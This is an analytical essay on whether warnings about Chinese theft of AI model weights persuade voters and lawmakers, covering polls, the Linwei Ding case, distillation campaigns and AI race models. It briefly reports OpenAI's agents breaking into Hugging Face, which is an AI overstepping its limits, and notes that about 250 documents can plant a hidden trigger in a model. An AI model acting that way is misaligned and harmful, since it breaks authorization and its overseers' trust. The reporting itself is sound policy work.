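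In June 2024, the Institute told voters about the priorities in a Senate plan for AI and asked which they preferred. Monitoring to keep AI from adversaries got 67%, safety testing got 63%, and federal research funding to keep the United States ahead got 30%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Voters liked keeping AI from adversaries much more than funding research to stay ahead of them, although some may simply dislike federal spending.

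### The lowest of eight results

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on its June 2026 poll, groups eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Support was lowest, at 59%, for letting government experts test the most advanced models for national security risks, which 23% opposed. It was highest, at 78%, for mandatory safety and security standards when the only alternative was no regulation, which 8% chose.

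The wording of the questions doesn't support the conclusion that talk of national security loses votes. The question about testing mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, but not China or theft. It also included the critics' view that testing could slow American AI and give the government too much influence over companies. The question that drew 78% compared standards with having no rules for developers, a much less attractive option.

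Another of the eight questions asked about a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. One of the supporters' reasons given in the question was that the bill would "stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology". The bill drew 71% support and 13% opposition. National security arguments therefore appeared in questions near both ends of the range of support.

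In the same poll by the Institute, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, while 7% disagreed. A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems had 86% support. But respondents heard no objection to either idea, and the statement about losing control asserted the danger as a fact. The gap between this 84% and the 70% support for a security mandate therefore doesn't show that loss of control is the better argument. The result still counts against the belief that ordinary voters dismiss the idea as science fiction.

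Opponents of safety measures can also reduce support for them by mentioning China. The Institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and included the opponents' argument that agreements could slow America down "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". The proposal was favoured by 55% and opposed by 26%, the lowest support for any proposal that people were asked to support or oppose in the poll. Republicans favoured it by 49% to 33%. The question also mentioned that foreign governments might influence American companies, so China may not be the only reason support was lower.

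### Is there a lead to steal?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) commissioned a poll of 2,076 registered voters at the height of its campaign against model "piracy". The polling company Morning Consult conducted it from 13 to 15 February 2025, and MacKenzie announced the results on 11 March, a week after ARI's panel on the subject. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 46% of voters were very concerned, and 28% somewhat concerned, that China's progress in AI could threaten American national security. Voters disagreed, by 48% to 30%, that Biden had done enough about "China's theft of and access to advanced U.S. technology".

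ARI asked voters about one remedy, restricting chip sales. The question began by telling them that China relies on American-designed chips to build its AI, and 73% agreed that the United States should restrict sales. ARI did not ask whether companies should have to secure their models, so the poll shows alarm about China and support for export controls but does not measure support for the security measures ARI had discussed at its panel.

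As MacKenzie reported, national security topped voters' list of AI issues for the Trump administration, with 63% choosing it, ahead of misinformation at 57% and deepfakes at 50%. The list didn't include losing control of AI, though respondents could write in an issue of their own.

How important Americans say it is to lead in AI depends on how pollsters ask. In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72% answered 6 or higher. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) calls this a "resounding yes" to the idea that the race is a must-win contest. From 22 to 28 June 2026, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults using verbal answers instead of numbers. Only 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, and 34% called it somewhat important (*What Americans think about the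 global AI race*, Pew Research Center, 2026). Some people who would choose 6 or 7 out of 10 would probably choose "somewhat" on a verbal scale.

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China led the world in AI, and again 72% answered 6 or higher. People who knew more about AI were no more or less worried, and RAND suggests that the answers reflect general feelings about China. If so, a warning about Chinese theft may persuade people who don't know what a model weight is, because it draws on an attitude they already hold, and it might teach them little about AI.

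Only 12% of Americans in Pew's survey thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, a more awkward result for anyone who warns that China will steal the American lead. Another 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Zhang and Dafoe had found a similar belief in an earlier survey, which asked respondents to rate one of the two countries, chosen at random, against other industrialised countries. Of those asked about China, 52% rated its AI research "above average" or "best in the world", compared with 46% of those asked about the United States.

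Members of Congress regularly hear that the United States leads China in AI, but most voters apparently don't believe it. An advocate who warns the public that theft threatens this lead would first have to convince people that it exists. She could instead talk about the damage a stolen model could do, which doesn't depend on who is ahead.

### Choosing between rules and the lead

People who oppose regulation often say that it will let China win. Pollsters have tested this by making voters choose.

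In the AI Policy Institute's late June 2024 poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach in the question meant preventing the release of tools that "terrorists and foreign adversaries" could use against the United States, so someone who cared only about beating China could have chosen it. TIME, however, presented the result as scepticism about racing China.

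Voters expressed a clearer preference on a second question in that poll. Half wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country, through safety restrictions and testing, from building a powerful AI system. Only 23% wanted the United States to build one as fast as possible to outpace China.

Other pollsters have asked similar questions. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) reports on a March 2025 survey of American voters. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports on a survey of American adults that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. The consultancy Public First got a different result.

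| Poll | What voters might lose by choosing caution | Chose caution | Chose speed or the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Faster development | 80% | 9% |
| Change Research, 2025 | Innovation | 62% | 20% |
| TIME, 2024 | The chance to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| Public First | The lead, to countries like China | 35% | 43% |

Support for caution falls as its possible drawbacks are described more specifically. Voters readily accept slower development, but fewer accept China taking the lead. The polls differ in wording, sample and date, so this pattern may be a coincidence. America's New Majority Project, which polls for a conservative audience, likewise concluded from its own results that the threat of China leading "can soften support" for restrictions on AI. It added that only a minority still favored rapid development.

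Change Research got the opposite result in a survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority had also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China down. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that guardrails were also more popular than leading China in technology in a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers worried about AI.

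Most of these results suggest that voters value both caution and the lead over China, and usually put caution first. Safety advocates could therefore warn voters about Chinese theft without immediately turning them against regulation. Mentioning the lead is still somewhat risky for advocates, because their opponents' best argument is also about the lead.

Voters who want to beat China may also favour rules on securing model weights. In January 2025 the Institute asked voters which of two ways of keeping a lead over China they preferred. Export controls and security requirements got 45%, subsidies and lighter regulation got 25%, and 30% weren't sure. Because the first option combined two policies, the result doesn't show how many voters wanted each.

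### Messages that make people act

People may agree with a pollster and never think about the subject again. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which warnings about AI would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. They work for a campaign agency and for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI risks.

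One survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages. Unlike an ordinary poll, this method, called maximum difference scaling, doesn't let people approve of every message.

Among the themes tested, which did not include China, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, came last.

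Existential risk came last, which is the best evidence in any of these studies that advocates need another argument for the public. That result is compatible with the AI Policy Institute's finding that 84% of respondents wanted Congress to address loss of control, because people can agree that a danger is serious and still find other dangers more pressing.

The test doesn't directly support choosing China as the other argument. The closest theme tested was weapons, which appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These groups are also the most likely to want American leadership. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. A warning about Chinese theft might appeal to the same people, but Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test one.

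Warnings about jobs and children may move more people than warnings about Chinese theft, but theft is a more natural argument for securing model weights. A parent who worries about chatbots has no obvious reason to care whether a spy can copy the model. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to broader rules, such as safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, but they warn that it could stall at measures like parental controls. Their examples of broader rules don't include secure storage of weights.

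The test also used only three messages per theme, so a single message could skew a theme's average. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and an unusually good or bad message about China could have misled researchers in the same way.

Conservatives and liberals reacted differently to a script about AI risk in focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing but conservatives didn't, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

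For the August groups, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future dangers seem plausible. This suggests that a true story about AI itself can persuade people who distrust predictions, including conservatives. But the evidence is weak, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, used new participants in August, and published no scores.

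Engagious reports that conservatives were more worried than liberals that China or another country would obtain chips and use them against Americans. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so their fear of China was a reason to negotiate.

Engagious also found in its first round that participants supported its six proposed policies, including government tests, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These ordinary voters reached what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy without sharing the same reasons. If the same is true of security for model weights, finding the best argument may matter less than advocates think.

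### From voters to legislators

Many of these studies come from people with something to gain from the results. The AI Policy Institute says its mission includes using public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action", so its polls are a lobbying tool as well as a source of evidence. It writes its own questions and recruits respondents from opt-in online panels. In 2023 it paid the pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar answers. This suggests its samples are sound, but the questions could still be slanted, because YouGov used the same wording.

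The Institute's release summarizing the early June 2024 poll appears to contain an error. It says the Institute forced voters to choose among four approaches to AI regulation, but it also reports that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures and 24% preferred self-regulation, which adds up to 104%. Either voters could support more than one approach or the figures come from different questions.

Forced-choice questions can also hide how little people care about an issue. Trippenbach and colleagues cite their own five-country survey, in which the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide it. If they are right, polls of voters are a poor guide to what Congress will do.

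The Institute reported 80% support for a security mandate in June 2024, but more than two years later Congress still hadn't passed a weight-security mandate for all frontier developers. If the polls are even roughly right, voters' opposition can't be the main obstacle. To be useful, the China-theft argument would have to persuade legislators, their staff or the companies that lobby them. No published experiment appears to have tested it on members of Congress or their staff. The belief that it works on them is based on hearings, speeches and the impressions of people in Washington.

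Advocates could at least run the missing experiment on voters. Every participant would read the same security rule and the same objection to its cost. One group would also read that Chinese spies might steal a model, a second that terrorists might steal it, and a third that the model might copy itself. A control group would read no reason for the rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, such as 70% support against 65%, the researchers would need nearly 1,400 people in each group, or about 5,500 in total, which is more than Pew surveyed.

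Researchers who test these messages should also ask participants whether the United States should slow its development of AI. Advocates who want both stronger security and slower development need to know whether using the threat of Chinese theft to argue for security reduces support for slowing down.

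## How strong the evidence of the threat is, and what overstating it costs

Public evidence strongly supports the claim that Chinese hackers steal American technology. It also shows that at least one engineer took AI secrets from an American company while building a business in China. But there is almost no public evidence about the theft of frontier model weights. Advocates who treat these claims as interchangeable risk being proved wrong in public.

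### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. By early 2023 he was founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

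The documents described the data centres where Google trains and runs large models, including its custom chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Prosecutors called 105 of the documents trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The Justice Department's list includes no model weights. Ding's company would still have had to build the machines and train its own model.

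In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires the thief to know or intend that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

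The ruling was narrow. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as finding too little evidence of what Ding knew or intended "during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe", when he was copying the files. Some of the prosecution's strongest evidence of a link to the state came after that period, in late 2023, when Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China match international standards in computing power.

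Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, as the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

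In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four others, using a law against the theft of trade secrets. The department said one of them, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

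The case gives advocates of stronger security good evidence that an employee can keep taking valuable AI secrets from a large, experienced company for about a year. It supports controls on insiders whether or not Beijing had any part in the theft.

### Intrusions, and what companies have told Congress

Reports of break-ins at AI companies are fewer and less conclusive. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff but not the public, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The people who got into OpenAI's systems in 2026 were Hacktron researchers, not Chinese spies.

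The security company Proofpoint found that a hacking group linked to China, which it calls TA419, had approached about ten specialists in subjects such as AI regulation and export controls, according to The Insider's *Китайские хакеры, связанные с властями КНР, выдавали себя за бывшую сотрудницу*. The hackers posed as experts, including a former White House official, and offered to collaborate on AI projects, then sent their targets to websites designed to steal passwords. Proofpoint concluded that they wanted to learn about American policy as well as steal technology. The campaign is evidence of Chinese spying related to AI, but its targets did not hold model weights.

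In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology and asked for more resources to protect AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Their experience makes their judgement of the threat worth taking seriously, but that judgement does not describe a particular theft.

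The companies should know the most about attempts to steal their weights. Senator Banks's letters asked for answers by 26 May 2026, but no company appears to have published a reply to these letters or to Khanna's September letter.

OpenAI and Anthropic did answer a different letter. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked both companies about their recent security incidents. Casar acknowledged in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that both had provided some information, but said that neither had been transparent enough. Those exchanges concerned the companies' own lapses, so they don't answer the question about Chinese attempts to steal model weights.

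### What the lack of known weight thefts shows

Reuters reported in October 2026 that few cases of stolen weights were known. How reassuring this is depends on how often the public would hear about a theft. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially sees a 20% or 50% chance that China has already stolen the weights of a leading American model. The table shows how likely she should consider this after learning that nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft.

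| Chance that a theft would become public | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% |

The lack of reports should reassure her a great deal if thefts usually come out, but hardly at all if they nearly always stay secret.

Many thefts would probably stay secret. Ding started copying files in May 2022, but the public didn't learn of it until prosecutors charged him in March 2024. He was also unusually careless. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who follows Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on a "marketing spree" with the technology. An intelligence service would have no reason to advertise what it had stolen, so careless thieves are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

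The government may also know more than it has revealed. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese AI has a classified annex. Outsiders can't tell whether the annex mentions stolen weights, and advocates can't use it as evidence.

But some clues suggest that model weights have not been stolen. A full set of weights is far larger than Ding's documents, so its theft would be easier to notice. And in February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). A company with a stolen copy of Claude and enough chips could have generated the answers privately. This suggests that the three companies did not have a usable copy of the version they were querying, but it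 is weak evidence about what a Chinese intelligence service might have.

Advocates can fairly say that a secret theft is possible and that the companies have not shown they could prevent one. But they shouldn't treat the lack of evidence of theft as a sign of the spies' skill, because then no finding could count against the claim.

### Lohn on China's abilities and motives

Because the evidence about weights is thin, the case for the threat depends mostly on what China can do and what it wants. Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, discussed both in his April 2026 testimony.

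China's ability to steal from technology companies is well established. Lohn cited the Titan Rain attacks on the American government and its contractors more than 20 years ago, and Operation Aurora, in which hackers stole intellectual property from large technology companies in 2009. He added that most major intrusions exploited basic failings such as default passwords and unencrypted data. Chinese hackers may therefore not need their best methods to break into a young company with poor security.

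He was more cautious about motive, telling the commission that until recently China had only limited reasons to steal AI. That was changing because the best models had begun to give their users an advantage in hacking. Companies with such models also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which makes these companies even more attractive to spies. A thief might want the lists more than the model, and a rule that protected only the model's weights would not cover them.

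Lohn described China's current incentives as "mixed". Beijing blocks American AI services, and the US commerce secretary had recently told the Senate that China had bought none of the advanced chips Washington had cleared for sale. Lohn thought Chinese leaders might fear depending on technology the United States could cut off in a crisis. They may also fear sabotage, since researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents are enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model.

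### Does China need American weights?

People who doubt that China is racing to superintelligence can build a strong case from this testimony. Lohn warned against assuming that China shares the American obsession with having the most capable model. He thinks Chinese companies are in "a different AI race" to reach as many users as possible with cheap or free models that are good enough.

Consistent with this view, Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would require. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the publication that Chinese developers were competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

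On this view, a Chinese company with those aims has little need for stolen weights and doesn't particularly want the lead they might bring. It can build good models with its own engineers, and distillation can help it catch up. A stolen model would be outdated within months. Stealing one would also be a large risk, because it might contain a hidden trigger, and if the company released it, American developers might recognise it and the company could face sanctions.

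The argument applies better to companies than to intelligence services. An intelligence service that wanted a hacking tool would need only one copy and would never have to release it. According to Just Security, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That assessment is compatible with Lohn's view of the race, since influence can come from cheap models that everyone uses, but it describes a government that cares a great deal about its position in AI.

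Beijing has also started to treat the most capable models as more sensitive. Luz Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Models that the ministry considers "world-leading" could face limits on use abroad. Since Beijing wants to keep these capabilities from foreigners, it presumably also sees the value of taking similar capabilities from them.

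Despite these doubts, Lohn wanted federal security rules that were more specific than the "generic demands" of the California and New York laws. He called it reasonable to expect developers of increasingly critical technology to have correspondingly rigorous defences. He thought the rules could exempt companies too small to afford to comply.

He suggested that if Congress didn't act, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA might be able to issue directives, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump. He also wanted Congress to require developers to prove they can protect their technology before giving them public help with energy, finance or regulation.

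His testimony shows that someone can describe China's motives as mixed and still ask for binding rules. China could develop stronger motives before the companies are ready, and that possibility is reason enough to start.

### The charge of fear-mongering

Other sceptics focus less on China than on the motives of the people issuing the warnings. In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to its own advantage. He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state AI regulation that was hurting start-ups.

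The best version of this criticism starts from the fact that people worried about AI have warned over the years of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and Chinese spies, and that some of them have asked for more oversight of developers after each warning. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that they wanted the oversight first and looked for a reason afterwards. Strict rules can also help large companies, which can afford compliance departments that their smaller competitors can't.

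A lawmaker who doesn't think the advocates are lying still has a reason to discount their warnings. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance that spies have got into a particular company. If an adviser would warn him in 80% of cases where they had and only 10% of cases where they hadn't, her warning should raise his estimate to about 77%. If she would give the same warning whatever the facts, his estimate should stay at 30%, even if she happens to be right.

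The criticism that AI companies use the Chinese threat to capture their regulators applies less to weight security than to AI regulation in general. When Anthropic's Jack Clark testified in 2025, he did not ask for a law on weight security in his opening statement, as a company seeking to capture its regulator might have been expected to do. California's SB 53 and Lohn's proposal would also spare most start-ups.

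Sacks's criticism of Anthropic was aimed at warnings about AI itself, and it gives no reason to think he considers the Chinese threat invented. Just Security reports that when DeepSeek released R1, Sacks himself said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models.

The pattern also has an innocent explanation, since an advocate who believes in several dangers will mention whichever is in the news. A lawmaker trying to tell her apart from an opportunist could ask what evidence would make her drop one of her reasons, or whether she had ever told an audience that a popular fear was exaggerated.

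### How advocates could lose credibility

An advocate can lose credibility by repeating a claim that turns out to be wrong. After the verdict in January 2026, a senior FBI official said that Ding had stolen Google's secrets "on behalf of China's government". Less than seven months later, the judge found that the evidence didn't support this. Advocates who had cited the case as proof of Chinese state espionage had to correct themselves or wait for the appeal. If they had said only that a Google engineer stole AI secrets while setting up a company in China, the ruling would not have affected their argument.

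A hidden motive could do more lasting damage. If a journalist obtained a memo in which a safety group told its staff to talk about Chinese spies because nobody in Congress cared about loss of control, lawmakers would have reason to doubt the group's next warning, even though the spies were real. No such memo is publicly known. Such a discovery would hurt safety advocates more than most lobbyists, because the danger they fear most is hard to check. A court can establish what an engineer copied but not what a future AI system will do, so lawmakers have to rely much more on the judgement of the person warning them about AI.

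Calling distillation theft is the mistake advocates are most likely to make, because so many others make it. In April 2026, members of the House select committee on China asked about distillation at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, 2026). Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has attributed part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation".

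It isn't absurd to call this theft. When Anthropic closed some of the fake accounts, others replaced them within hours. But Just Security, which favours sanctions against these companies, acknowledges that the law is unclear on whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. It also discusses the charge that American developers are hypocritical, because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet. The House Homeland Security Committee's report also finds that American companies help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

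The larger problem for advocates of a weight-security mandate is that distillers don't need the weights. The agencies' September advisory concerned distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If an advocate cites those campaigns, a company's lobbyist can truthfully reply that better weight security would not have stopped any of them. Lawmakers may then doubt the advocate's other evidence, including evidence that does support the mandate.

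### The reply that honesty costs nothing

Advocates can answer that none of this applies to a true claim made openly. An advocate might tell a committee that Chinese hackers have stolen American technology for two decades and that a Google engineer took AI secrets while founding a company in China. She could add that nobody has publicly shown that China has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that she also worries about terrorists and about AI systems escaping control. Because she had already disclosed the limits of her evidence and her other concerns, a later court ruling or leaked memo could do little to embarrass her.

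This is a good answer to the charge of deception, but a careful advocate's reputation could still suffer from a politician's exaggeration, because lawmakers may not distinguish between the people who warned them about China.

There is some evidence that exaggerating about China has damaged people's credibility, though none of it concerns a safety group. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, ended in 2022 after critics complained that it cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese origin.

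Two more recent signs are weaker, and neither is about Chinese theft. Transformer quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as calling the idea of imminent AGI "harmful and now effectively proven wrong", which shows an official holding a forecast against the people who made it. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* says the leading AI companies' frequent warnings can sound like hyperbole, but this is one journalist's comment.

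Officials have meanwhile taken the threat of theft more seriously. The White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web, and the State Department imposed its sanctions on Ding's company two months after the judge dismissed the espionage charges. No published survey appears to cover whether members of Congress or their staff trust safety groups less because of what those groups say about China, so any such loss of trust is conjecture.

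## Does the argument speed up the race?

An accurate and openly made warning about Chinese theft could still make AI more dangerous if it led American developers to hurry. For that to happen, lawmakers or executives would have to conclude from the warning that China is close behind, or soon could be. They would then have to push for speed, although they could tighten security instead. The extra speed would also have to reduce safety work or weaken the rules that require it.

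Warnings about Chinese theft might not make people more alarmed about China. Someone who hears that China copies American models might decide that China depends on them and is no great threat on its own. Voters also have little room to become more alarmed, since more than half of the Americans in Pew's 2026 survey already thought China was level with the United States or ahead. A warning is more likely to change the minds of officials, who usually hear that America leads and may not have considered how quickly a theft could end that lead.

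The belief that a rival is close has sped up a dangerous project before. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the Manhattan Project, where the Americans put development ahead of safety partly because they were unsure of German progress. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

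### A model of teams that skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how rivalry could lead to carelessness. In it, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works safely. If the winner chose 0.8, for example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

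The model also includes "enmity", meaning how much each team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leading team has a skill of 1.5, the second team has 1.0, and both know this. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a care level of 0.5. The second team could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain, so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would take the chance to win with a few precautions still in place. In general, the leader's care equals the gap in skill divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

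Theft and hostility both make this race more dangerous. If enmity is 0.5, the leader in the example can be completely safe. But if the second team steals enough to raise its skill to 1.4, the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader's care falls to 0.2, and the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 80%. Without theft, doubling enmity to 1 raises the chance from zero to 50%.

On the same numbers, a warning that was certain to prevent the theft but doubled enmity would reduce the danger only if the theft had been more than 62.5% likely without it. If the warning raised enmity only from 0.5 to 0.6, that threshold would fall to about 21%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an advocate's tone could matter as much as her facts.

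Armstrong and his co-authors also calculated the average danger when chance decides each team's skill. Their formulas give the following results:

| Teams | Enmity | Range of skill | Danger if nobody knows any team's skill | Danger if each team knows only its own | Danger if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
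| Three | 1 | 0 to 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding a third team raises the danger in every column. This gives advocates a reason to worry about theft, which could bring another competitor into the race. It also means that American companies can endanger one another without China's involvement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that an industry split among more firms puts more of its resources into speed.

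### Could secrecy make the race safer?

In the first three rows of the table, the danger rises as the teams learn more. Two rivals who know that they are close have a strong reason to cut precautions. If better security hid how good each company's models were, it could move a race from the last column to the one before it, and in the first row the danger would fall from 42% to 33%. The China-theft argument might then reduce the danger by making companies more secretive, even though it would also make them more hostile.

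This is a weak reason to expect security to slow the race. A company can guard its weights perfectly and still reveal its models' abilities through published test results and the experience of millions of customers. The safest column also describes teams that don't know their own skill, and no security rule could create that condition. In the bottom row, where skill counts for less, more openness makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement.

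Later models support openness more strongly. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the outcome, and found that rivals are safer when they know each other's abilities, unless a small advantage almost guarantees victory. Rivals who learn that they are far apart in ability compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger from rivals who learn that they are closely matched.

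In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the better of the two companies' models gets ahead of that research. If each company can hide its models' new abilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes an arrangement to go slowly harder to keep. An advocate could answer this objection by asking companies to keep their weights secret but disclose what their unreleased models can do.

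Protecting a country's lead may not make the race safer. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, shows that a wider gap between rivals reduces the danger when they are not very hostile but increases it when they are. A country far behind a bitter enemy may use a risky system before it knows how to make it safe. Securing model weights to preserve the American lead would therefore work best if advocates could get the measures adopted without making the United States and China more hostile to each other.

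### What racing does to safety research

A developer in a hurry may assign fewer people to safety. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fierce competition draws human and AI labour towards making systems more capable and fending off rivals. They also argue that racing makes the remaining safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of measuring how dangerous a model is and forecasting when the next one will become too dangerous to handle, which helps only if the developer is willing to hold back when the results are bad.

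The same two researchers, writing with Rendall in October 2026, described three dangers of an American race to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, or people might lose control of what they built. The researchers fear that China, which does not seem to be racing now, may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much anyone's warnings have changed the speed of development.

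### China as an argument against safety rules

In an early paper on the language of an AI race, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the harm of talking about a race from the harm of having one. A real race would make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners, and the winner might gain dangerous power. But they thought talk alone could also do damage, by encouraging suspicion and leaving less room for careful discussion of how to govern AI. On this view, a warning about China could make AI more dangerous by persuading lawmakers to drop a safety rule, even if it didn't speed up any developer.

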